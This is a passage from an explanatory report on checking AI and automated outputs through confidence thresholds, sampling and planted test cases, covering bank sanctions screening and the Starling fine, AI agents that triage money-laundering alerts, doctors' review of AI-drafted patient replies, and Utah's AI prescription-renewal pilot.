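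Drift, such as a new invoice layout, is more serious than bad luck because the guarantee holds only if live outputs come from the same source as the test outputs. Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another. In the 16 trials where the model's error rate was above the limit, the thresholds failed to keep errors within the limit 14 times. Correcting the original threshold cannot make up for testing on the wrong kind of document.

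### One threshold, eight review loads

A firm can also change what a score means by rewriting a prompt. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke tested eight configurations, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning. Their accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

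Yorke then applied the same hypothetical rule to all eight, under which every output with a score below 0.99 would go to a reviewer. The share of outputs the rule flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

| | Flagged for review | Accuracy of all outputs | Accuracy of unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

The flagged outputs included about two-thirds of the errors with the default prompt, but at most 3% with step-by-step reasoning. If a firm had switched to step-by-step reasoning and kept its old threshold, its reviewers would have seen almost none of the errors.

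Yorke's program took the score from a particular point in the model's text. When the model reasoned first, that point could come before the final answer, so the score may have measured something other than confidence in that answer. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. A firm could easily make the same mistake, and its reviewers would probably welcome the lighter workload.

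Agreement between configurations was not a safe substitute for a confidence score. All eight configurations gave the same label to 191 questions that the human coders had labelled differently. Some of those human labels may be debatable, but configurations of one model can also make the same mistake. Yorke also examined 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that organisations are expected to carry out testing and human oversight but are left to decide how to use a score to select outputs for review.

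### When routing by confidence is defensible

A firm can reasonably use confidence scores to choose what staff read if it has tested the scores on its own recent documents, with the model and prompt it will use, and set the threshold on cases not used to build the score. It must also be able to tolerate the errors that remain. A 1% limit on errors may be acceptable for invoice descriptions but not for account numbers, which staff or software can check every time.

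Staff should not choose which outputs to read by confidence alone. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends also weighing the effect of an error, whether the reviewer can do anything about it, and the cost of review. An output with 97% confidence that releases a large payment may deserve attention before one with 80% confidence that fills in a fax number. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) advises reporting both the share of outputs that people review and the rate of critical errors among the rest.

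A supplier's default confidence threshold is not evidence of any particular error rate. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype for insurance claims with a default threshold of 0.7, and recommends both filtering by confidence and regular audits against experts' work.

Those audits need to include a random sample of the unflagged outputs, because the system doesn't flag the mistakes it makes with high confidence. After a change like the one in Yorke's experiment, reviewers would receive fewer outputs and make fewer corrections, and a manager could mistake this for progress.

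The sample can be small. In the example with a 95% threshold, about 1.1% of unread outputs are wrong, so a random sample of 300 a month would contain three or four errors on average. If the firm investigates whenever it finds seven or more, it will have a false alarm in about 6% of months. If the error rate rises to 3%, the firm has about a 79% chance of noticing in the first month. These figures hold only if the staff reading the sample catch every error, so they should read slowly and without seeing the system's confidence.

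## Bank screening and alerts: automated decisions that need testing

Banks were sorting records by score long before language models could produce confidence scores. Their software checks customers and payments against rules, sends those that cross a threshold to an analyst, and lets the rest through. Reviewing every alert wouldn't show a bank what the software missed, so it also has to check records that raised no alert.

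### From record to report

Banks run two main kinds of check. Sanctions screening compares names with official lists of people and organisations that the bank may not serve. Transaction monitoring looks for patterns that suggest money laundering. Vis (2022), in *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models*, a master's thesis written with the Dutch bank Rabobank, divides monitoring into stages, and screening works in much the same way:

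1. The software compares a record with its rules or gives it a score. If the result crosses the threshold, the software raises an alert.
2. An analyst makes some simple checks and closes the alert if the activity looks legitimate.
3. An experienced analyst investigates the remaining cases in depth.
4. The bank decides whether to report the case to the authorities, which in the UK means the National Crime Agency.

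Screening software clears most records without human review. When Starling, a UK digital bank, rescreened its 3.5 million customers against the sanctions list in February 2023, the software raised about 48,000 alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. More than 98% of the customers passed without anyone looking at them. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) cites an industry estimate that 90% to 95% of alerts are false.

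Vis gives an example of how a rule can miss a crime. A gang splits a large sum into small deposits at several banks and then sends the money abroad. A bank might raise an alert whenever a customer moves more than 90% of a deposit to another account within seven days. The gang can avoid this alert by waiting eight days. Analysts could then miss the gang even if they judged every alert correctly.

### Testing just below and just above the line

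Banks look for such misses with below-the-line testing. They investigate a sample of cases that fell just short of the threshold, as if those cases had triggered alerts. In above-the-line testing, they examine alerts that just crossed the threshold to see whether they could raise it without losing many useful alerts.

Suppose a bank's software raises an alert whenever a customer sends more than £10,000 abroad in a month. Last year it raised 3,000 alerts, and analysts found 300 of them suspicious. The bank will tolerate a suspicious share of up to 5% in any £1,000 band below the line, and it wants 95% confidence that the true share is no higher. Vis calls such a limit a risk tolerance level. The bank draws 200 random cases from each of three bands and adds them to the analysts' normal queue. These figures are invented:

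| Sent abroad in a month | Cases last year | Suspicious, out of 200 sampled | Share | Highest plausible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £9,000 to £9,999 | 4,000 | 8 | 4% | 7.1% |
| £8,000 to £8,999 | 6,000 | 2 | 1% | 3.1% |
| £7,000 to £7,999 | 9,000 | 0 | 0% | 1.5% |

The last column gives the upper limit at 95% confidence. The top band fails the test because its true share could be as high as 7.1%, although the observed 4% looks acceptable. The other two bands pass, so the bank lowers the threshold to £9,000.

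Lowering the threshold adds 4,000 alerts a year, of which about 160 will be suspicious. At 30 minutes each, the added alerts take 2,000 hours to review. If the samples are representative, about 220 suspicious cases lay in the three bands, so the old threshold caught 300 of 520, or 58%. The lower threshold would catch about 88%. That estimate may be too high, because the clean band could still contain over 100 suspicious cases and nobody has sampled anything below £7,000.

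The bank also reviews 200 alerts between £10,000 and £10,999 and finds 12 suspicious. That 6% rate is lower than the average across all alerts, but raising the threshold to £11,000 would mean missing those 12. If a bank found none in several hundred, it might raise the threshold and spend the analysts' time on another rule.

The share of suspicious cases among those below the line is the false omission rate, which lawyers in document disclosure call elusion. A bank can measure it over everything below the line or only over a band next to it. If 500,000 cases lay below £10,000 and only those 220 were suspicious, a random sample of 200 from the whole group would have about a 92% chance of containing none of them. Sampling from the band next to the line is much more likely to show that the line is in the wrong place.

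Below-the-line testing is less useful against criminals who stay well below the threshold. A gang that knows about the £10,000 rule may send £2,000 from each of five accounts, and no reasonable adjustment to the threshold will catch it. The testing helps a bank adjust a rule it already has. To find out whether it needs another rule, such as one that links accounts paying the same recipient, the bank must use other evidence, including past investigations and occasional samples from far below the threshold.

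A bank has to investigate another sample of cases for every threshold it tries. In one of Vis's experiments, with 20 possible levels and 264 cases per sample, testing the levels one by one could take 5,280 investigations. Vis recommends bisection, which starts in the middle and discards half of the remaining levels after each result, so it needs only about five samples, or 1,320 investigations. Among the strategies Vis compared, bisection needed the fewest reviews and ended close to the correct threshold. But Vis used synthetic data, and the method relies on the share of suspicious cases falling fairly steadily with distance from the line. If that share falls and then rises again, bisection can discard the wrong half.

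### Checking the analysts

All these figures depend on analysts' judgement, because a bank seldom learns whether a customer was laundering money. In the example, the threshold moved because analysts considered eight cases suspicious. If they had considered only four of them suspicious, the highest plausible share would have been 4.5%, and the threshold would have stayed at £10,000.

Reviewer calibration reduces this problem. If two analysts review the same 50 old cases and one escalates five while the other escalates twelve, they need to agree on what counts as suspicious before anyone uses their findings to set a threshold. As in document disclosure, they should judge the sampled cases without knowing which side of the threshold each case fell on.

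A bank also needs to sample the alerts its analysts have closed and have someone else reinvestigate them. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) lists poor handling of alerts among the common causes of suspected sanctions breaches. At one wholesale bank, the software flagged salary payments, but analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped the required escalation and missed the payments' connection to a sanctioned shipowner's vessels.

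Where true matches are very rare, a random sample of closed alerts probably won't show whether an analyst would recognise one. Among the firms whose screening the FCA describes, 95% had found no true match among their clients since 2022. An analyst at such a firm may close thousands of alerts without seeing a true match, and a sample of 300 of those alerts will probably contain none.

### Planting test names

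A bank can deal with this by planting test cases with known answers. It creates a fictitious customer with a name from the sanctions list and checks whether the software raises an alert. The bank can also check how analysts respond by leaving the test customer in their queue, as long as someone removes the record before it triggers a real report or blocks a real payment.

The FCA does something similar with an analytical tool that it built itself, which the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls*, an earlier report, describes. In the results it published in 2026, 90% of alerts raised during testing correctly identified the sanctioned party when names matched exactly. For names with small changes, such as a minor spelling variation, it was 75%. These are shares of the alerts, so they don't reveal how many test names raised no alert at all. The FCA also found several specific reasons why names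 got through:

- Titles and honorifics lowered the match score until it fell below the threshold.
- Some systems excluded one-word names, or names containing digits, by default.
- Long names exceeded a character limit and failed without raising an alert.
- Lists from outside suppliers contained errors and omissions, or arrived late.

Several firms had to ask their supplier why a name had failed. A good set of test names would include each of these types, names added to the list that week, and some similar names that should not raise an alert. The bank should enter them where real customers enter their details, not directly into the matching software. Testing only the matching software would have missed the fault at one wholesale bank, where a broken data feed between two systems left a set of transactions unscreened for a long time.

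Language models can help match variant names. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a US Federal Reserve study, tested them on 2,756 pairs of organisation names or street addresses. Some pairs described the same organisation or address in slightly different words. Others looked alike but referred to different ones, such as "Havin Bank Limited" and "Haven Banking Co." Traditional matching software gave both kinds similar scores. The larger language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best traditional method and detected 11% more true matches.

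The language models were also, on average, more than 10,000 times slower than the traditional software. Allen and Hatfield suggest leaving easy pairs to the traditional software and sending only uncertain ones to a language model. This nearly halved the running time without losing accuracy. They didn't test a complete screening system, and they left out the names of individuals because these raise transliteration problems. A language model also helped write the difficult pairs.

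### Starling Bank: 39 names out of 3,088

Between 20 July 2017 and 30 January 2023, a faulty setting made Starling's automated system check its individual customers against only those people on the UK sanctions list who had UK citizenship or residency. They made up 39 of the 3,088 people on the list. A sanctioned person outside that group could have opened an account without raising an alert, and at least one sanctioned person did open one.

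Starling's compliance staff found the fault when they began a full review of sanctions screening in January 2023. They noticed that the system had raised no sanctions alerts for individual customers since 1 July 2022. The bank had no formal method for testing or calibrating the system, either when it was introduced or later, and no record that anyone had done so. Management received no figures on how many alerts the system raised or how that number changed over time.

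Testing the system with one name drawn at random from the list would very probably have exposed the fault, because there was about a 99% chance that the system would not raise an alert for it. The random draw is important because a tester who chose a famous oligarch with a house in London might have picked one of the 39 and concluded that the screening worked.

Counting alerts would have taken even less work. The rescreening in February 2023 produced about 14 alerts for every 1,000 customers. Even at a tenth of that rate, a bank that screens 10,000 new customers should expect about 14 alerts, and the chance of getting none is roughly one in a million. The bank had no alerts for seven months and should have asked why within weeks.

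The other tests would have done little to find the 3,049 missing people. The software never compared them with the customers, so it produced no alerts about them that could be closed and later sampled. It also gave them no scores, so below-the-line testing, which looks at scores just short of the threshold, would not have found them. A better matching model would have missed them for the same reason.

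The FCA had identified part of the problem in March 2021, nearly two years before the review. It wrote to Starling that, despite its stated policy, the bank screened customers only against records of sanctioned individuals known to live in the UK or have links to it. Starling had accepted the risk that someone might move to the UK without the authorities knowing, but gave little reason for doing so. Even if a test had exposed this gap, someone at the bank would still have had to be willing to treat it as a fault instead of an accepted limitation.

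In September 2024 the FCA fined Starling £28,959,426, reduced from £40,959,426 because the bank agreed to settle. Starling had also opened 54,359 accounts for high-risk or higher-risk customers after agreeing not to, and the fine covered this too, so it was not a penalty for the screening fault alone. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings and apologised.

Fixing the screening took much longer than a test would have. Starling's payment screening also had problems, including the use of a tool designed for customers' names, so the bank rechecked nearly four million payments. This took from May 2023 to September 2024 and produced 795,712 alerts. Even at five minutes per alert, analysts would have needed about 66,000 hours to review them. Starling also began screening customers daily instead of every 14 days, set up regular tests and had outside testers check both systems.

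### Which model rules apply in late 2026

The FCA punished the screening failure under a general principle that firms must organise their affairs responsibly and have adequate risk management. Banks also have more specific guidance on models, and the US guidance has recently changed.

From April 2011, the main US guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also replaces a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

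The new guidance still covers testing, validation and monitoring, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). It also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it.

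The guidance covers banks' alert systems unevenly. It applies to a statistical model that scores payments but probably not to a simple rule that flags every transfer over $10,000, although that may be less clear if the bank used statistical sampling to choose the threshold. It doesn't apply to a language model that investigates the resulting alerts. US banks are still legally required to run effective controls against money laundering, so they can't leave such an agent untested. They have to work out the tests themselves, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* observes.

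The agencies plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including generative AI and agents. They had not yet made the request in July 2026, according to the consultancy CRA's briefing *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

The UK's equivalent is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, which leaves out many smaller banks. Its definition of a model is broad and doesn't exclude AI. It also asks firms to consider applying the relevant model controls to complex rule-based methods that matter to their decisions, even if these don't count as models. A large UK bank therefore has less reason than an American one to leave its alert rules or AI agent out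 of those controls.

### AI agents that close alerts

Until recently, people reviewed the records that screening flagged. Some banks, including Starling, now give that work to AI agents. Starling's agent takes an alert from the monitoring system, investigates it, writes up the evidence and issues a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts*. That speed is not evidence of accuracy. The bank has not disclosed how many alerts the agent handles, how many alerts were false before the bank introduced it, or how far people review its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it works with a person on the loop or with no person involved.

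The US supplier FIS has an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The agent gathers the records and recommends an outcome, but an analyst must confirm every closure. Amalgamated Bank, which helped to design it, expects the time for first reviews of alerts to fall by more than 90%, though The Paypers points out that this is a projection. If a review that took 20 minutes takes less than two, the analyst can read the agent's summary but can't check much of the evidence behind it.

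McKinsey reports in The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%* that banks have reduced human processing time by more than 40%. The consultancy also found that AI agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when measured against a checklist. However, a complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion, and McKinsey sells advice on such projects. It also estimates that 30% to 50% of the agents in a network may have to work on quality assurance and traceability, a figure that is perhaps more useful to a bank planning its costs.

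Independent evidence on accuracy is less encouraging. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a language model that sorts alerts using retrieved evidence and must cite its sources and list the evidence for and against escalation. The researchers also change small details of a case to check whether the recommendation and reasons change sensibly. With all these features, 98% of the citations were valid, but the F1 score for deciding which alerts to escalate was only 0.62.

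F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If both were 62%, the system would close 38% of the alerts that it should have escalated. But an F1 of 62% is also consistent with 90% recall and 47% precision, which might suit a bank well, or with 45% recall and perfect precision, which would be alarming. A bank considering such a tool should therefore ask for recall separately. It should also avoid mistaking good citations for good decisions, because citations are much easier for a reviewer to confirm.

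*AMLBench* (2026) tests agents on more open-ended investigations. An agent starts with clues from a real incident and has to trace stolen or laundered funds across a blockchain, using the transactions it finds to decide where to search next. The researchers keep the tools and instructions the same and change only the language model, so that they can compare models fairly. Banks need the same kind of comparison whenever a supplier replaces the model inside an agent.

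A bank can test its own agent with both random samples and planted cases. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 alerts a month, 500 of which deserve escalation, and catches 90% of those. It closes about 9,000 alerts, 50 of them wrongly. A random sample of 300 closures would contain fewer than two mistakes on average, and about one sample in five would contain none. If the catch rate then fell to 70%, the sample would contain about five mistakes, an increase that reviewers could overlook. If the bank planted 100 alerts that deserved escalation, the agent would miss about ten at the 90% catch rate and 30 at the 70% rate.

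Planted cases only cover kinds of crime the bank already knows about, so the bank still needs the random sample to find new ones. Analysts should check the sampled closures blind too, working from the original records.

The agent's mistakes can also lead a bank to set its thresholds wrongly. If the agent wrongly closes most of the alerts just above a threshold, an above-the-line test that relies on its decisions will make those alerts look worthless. The bank may then raise the threshold, and similar suspicious customers will no longer trigger alerts for the agent to review. People should therefore investigate the cases that a bank uses to set its thresholds, even where an agent handles the daily queue.

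## AI-drafted replies to patients: what individual review misses

Hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients' messages usually have a clinician read each reply before it goes out. This review is the main safeguard against wrong or dangerous answers, but in experiments doctors have missed many of the errors it is meant to catch.

### How a draft becomes a reply

Patients write through an online portal to ask about symptoms, test results and medicines. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, describe how a Dutch university hospital used AI to draft the answers in 2024:

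1. The software sorts the message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork.
2. GPT-4 receives instructions for that category, the message and some facts from the patient's record, such as allergies and current medicines, and drafts a reply.
3. The clinician sees the message and the draft, and chooses to start from the draft or from a blank page.
4. The clinician finishes the reply and sends it. The hospital blocked clinicians from sending a draft straight to the patient.

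The hospital tested each version of the instructions on at least 20 old messages per category, and six doctors then tried out the system for three months. A system with an error rate of about 14% could still get all 20 messages right, so the hospital still relied heavily on clinicians to catch errors in the drafts.

Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of the 919 replies, but only about a quarter of all replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. Staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Low use offers some protection because a clinician who discards a bad draft can't pass on its errors, but errors in the drafts clinicians keep can still reach patients.

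### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

In 2025 the journal npj Digital Medicine published a simulation by Biro and colleagues that measured how often doctors correct errors in such drafts. Twenty primary-care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of them:

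- a typo in the name of a medicine
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's illness as a stomach bug, when the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and that only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four. Each error got past at least 13 doctors, and only five noticed the ketoacidosis. Between seven and nine doctors sent each flawed draft unchanged, so at least four others edited the draft and still left the error in. The average catch rate of about one-third is well below the 60% assumed earlier for an insurer's quick review of its letters.

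Afterwards, 19 of the doctors said the drafts were helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance, 16 said it reduced their mental workload and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had just sent a reply containing one of the errors. A hospital will therefore learn very little about whether the drafts are safe by surveying its doctors.

The one-third figure is imprecise. If seven of 20 doctors catch an error, the true catch rate for that error could be anywhere from about 15% to 59%, and four errors can't represent all the mistakes a model might make. The study also had no group of doctors who wrote their replies unaided, so it doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft that called it a stomach bug.

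### Faulty advice in controlled experiments

A randomised trial in Pakistan comes closer to isolating the effect of the AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports that 44 doctors worked through six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered advice, while the rest could consult advice in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

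Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases in which the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right was 18.3 points lower with the faulty advice.

These averages include the three cases where the advice was sound. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted it. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial measures how much worse the doctors did with bad advice than with good advice. It can't show whether they would have done better without AI.

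Training and experience help less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
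|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions better than their colleagues, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

### Why doctors miss the errors

Automation bias explains part of these results. Finding reasons for a suggested answer takes less effort than starting again. A doctor who reads "this sounds like a stomach bug" may look for vomiting in the child's message and find it, without asking what else could cause it.

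More reliable drafts make the problem worse. Biro and colleagues thought that the doctors may have paid less attention because most of the drafts were fine. Serious errors may be rarer in everyday use than in the study, where they appeared in four of 18 drafts. If 1% of drafts contain a serious error, a doctor who reads 20 a day will see, on average, one such error in a five-day week. She gets little practice at finding errors, and because she so rarely finds one, checking can seem a waste of time.

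Fluent writing may also make readers less careful, since people often take a clumsy sentence as a sign of careless thinking. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," says Sarah Preum, a computer scientist quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The effect on readers is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly.

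Omissions are harder to find than false statements because nothing on the page is wrong. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, makes this point and also reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks odd in its sentence, but a reply can read well even when it leaves out that the patient should go to hospital. This probably isn't the only reason reviewers miss errors, because at least 13 doctors in the simulation let through a visibly misspelt medicine.

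Real drafts also seem to contain clinical errors more often than writing problems. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, ran an automated checker on 1,570 drafts from Stanford's health system and flagged about a fifth of them. A doctor then reviewed 100 and found errors of clinical reasoning in 54 and problems with communication or readability in 16. The researchers deliberately included a large share of flagged drafts in the 100, so these aren't the rates for all drafts. Still, a clinician who reads mainly for tone and clarity would approve many of the faulty ones.

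Time pressure can also weaken review. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept part of the draft took a median of 153 seconds per reply, against 157 for those who started from a blank page. They spent less time writing but about 20 seconds longer before they started to write. If managers expect drafts to save time, clinicians are therefore likely to save it by spending less time reading them. Dartmouth researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors warn that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply, which would give a busy doctor a reason to send the draft unedited.

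### What a simulation leaves out

The catch rate in practice could be higher or lower than the one-third seen in the simulation. Doctors in a simulation may be less careful because there is no real patient to harm. They also don't know the person who is writing, whereas a family doctor who remembers that a patient had a clot last year may react to "my calf is sore" before she reads the draft. But doctors in practice may miss more when they answer messages at nine in the evening after a full clinic, which volunteers in a study don't have to do.

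Which drafts clinicians choose to use also matters. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a live pilot in which clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. That is far below the 35% to 45% of doctors who sent each flawed draft unchanged in the simulation, where they had a draft to edit for every message. The review also includes a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Neither figure measures how many dangerous replies a hospital's own patients receive, which is the number the hospital most needs.

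### Which remedies work

Warning the doctor about doubtful advice is the most direct remedy with trial evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the researchers had again planted serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

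The trial tested the two warnings together. The traffic light probably had the larger effect, because it differed from case to case and could point to the faulty ones. It is a form of routing by confidence and has the same weakness. If the other models make the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light on a bad answer and may check it less than she would with no light.

Stanford's checker could provide similar warnings for replies to patients. It looks up to five similar past questions and clinicians' answers to them, which a language model uses to judge the new draft. In a test on 100 messages labeled by one doctor, it found 58% of the specific errors, and more than half of the errors it reported were false alarms. Doctors who receive that many false alarms may soon learn to ignore the warnings.

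Asking clinicians for their own view first, so that the AI's answer doesn't shape it, did not raise scores in a trial of 70 doctors. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85% overall and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 8.9 points higher.

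This result is weaker evidence against the remedy than it seems. The trial included no planted errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors it assisted, so a doctor could usually score higher by agreeing with it. The trial doesn't show which order is better when the AI is wrong. The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. When it received a doctor's answers first, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases examined, compared with 3% when it worked independently. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore keep the doctor's notes out of the model's prompt.

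Before opening an AI-drafted reply, the doctor could write down the one thing the reply must include. If she had typed "Go to A&E now", which takes a few seconds, a draft about stomach bugs would look wrong at once. No trial described here has tested this.

Showing sources will probably help with only some errors. A link to current vaccination guidance would let a doctor catch out-of-date advice quickly. But a source supports only what the draft says, so a reply that overlooks a blood clot could still cite an accurate page about muscle strain. The bank alert tool described earlier made many poor decisions even though 98% of its citations were valid.

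The evidence for limiting workload comes from outside medicine. US patent examiners searched less and approved more as their time per application fell. Doctors probably wouldn't behave very differently, but none of these medical trials varied the number of drafts or the time for each. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the model what to change took them less effort than editing the text directly, but it introduced errors.

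A hospital can also plant errors in the drafts its clinicians receive, as a bank plants test names in its analysts' queue. If a clinician tries to send a reply that still contains a planted error, the software must block it and then point out the error. Planting errors measures the catch rate and may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, though the medical trials above did not test that.

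### What a low edit rate means

Hospitals can easily record how much clinicians change each draft. Like any drop in corrections, a falling edit rate can mean better drafts or less careful reading. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) identifies two risks: drafts that need heavy editing add to clinicians' work, and poor drafts that nobody edits reach patients.

A study of clinical notes shows that edit rates are hard to interpret. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The median note had 9% of its words changed, and 14.9% of notes had no changes. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Because the doctors all used the same tool, such a wide range must partly reflect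 their specialties, habits and care, as well as the quality of the drafts.

The doctors also rated 356 of the draft notes. They found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and errors that risked serious harm in 5.3%. The notes were of their own consultations, so they could compare each one with their memory, which a doctor answering a portal message can't do. But these figures leave out any errors the doctors overlooked.

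A high edit rate doesn't prove that reviewers are catching errors either, because a count of changed words doesn't distinguish a new greeting from a corrected dose. The eye doctors in Sharma and colleagues' study mostly edited to adapt generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations. By contrast, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that edits to clinical facts, such as test orders and symptoms, were far more common than edits to style in notes from 200 consultations.

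Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unedited notes as an early sign that doctors' vigilance is changing. That is sensible as an alarm, but someone then has to find the cause. An independent second check can do this. Suppose two clinics each send 85% of their drafts unedited, and at each clinic a second clinician examines a random sample of 400 drafts that colleagues used. These figures are invented:

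| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts sent unedited | 85% | 85% |
| Drafts with a serious error | 8 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| Errors corrected before sending | 6 | 12 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 30% |
| Replies sent with a serious error | 0.5% | 7% |

Clinics A and B have identical edit rates, but Clinic A has good drafts and Clinic B has inattentive reviewers. To tell these cases apart, the second clinician has to judge both the original draft and the sent reply. Reading only the sent replies would reveal the 0.5% and 7% error rates, but not how many errors the first reviewers caught.

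The second clinician should read the patient's message and record first, then write down what a good reply needs before reading the draft. Otherwise she may overlook the same omissions as her colleague. She also shouldn't know whether her colleague edited the draft. Even then she will miss some errors, probably the difficult ones her colleague also missed, so the true catch rate is likely to be lower than the sample suggests.

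Clinic A's catch rate is based on eight errors and could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. To collect 40 naturally occurring errors, the clinic would need to examine about 2,000 drafts, which would take more than 300 hours at ten minutes each. Planting 40 errors would be much quicker. Clinic B already knows enough to act, and could stop using AI drafts for messages about new symptoms, where a missed emergency does the most harm. Clinicians would write those replies until the drafts improve.

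## Prescription renewals in Utah: conditions for ending case-by-case review

Utah is testing whether doctors can gradually stop checking an AI system's decisions about patients. Since January 2026, a system made by Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions, and a doctor has reviewed each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Under the plan, doctors will later review renewals only after they have gone to the pharmacy, and eventually they will review only a sample. Garfield.Law has a similar plan for its debt claims, but a wrong prescription renewal can put a patient in hospital.

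Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, so Doctronic needed a temporary exemption from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "Draft" in its title, it is the signed version. It took effect on 24 October 2025 for 12 months, and the company may request one extension of up to 12 more months.

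### Which prescriptions the AI may renew

The AI can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug or change the treatment. The original list had 192 drugs eligible for renewal, including melatonin, vitamin E, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

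The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, but the same memorandum says that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and counts thyroid tests among the results that can inform a renewal.

A request goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
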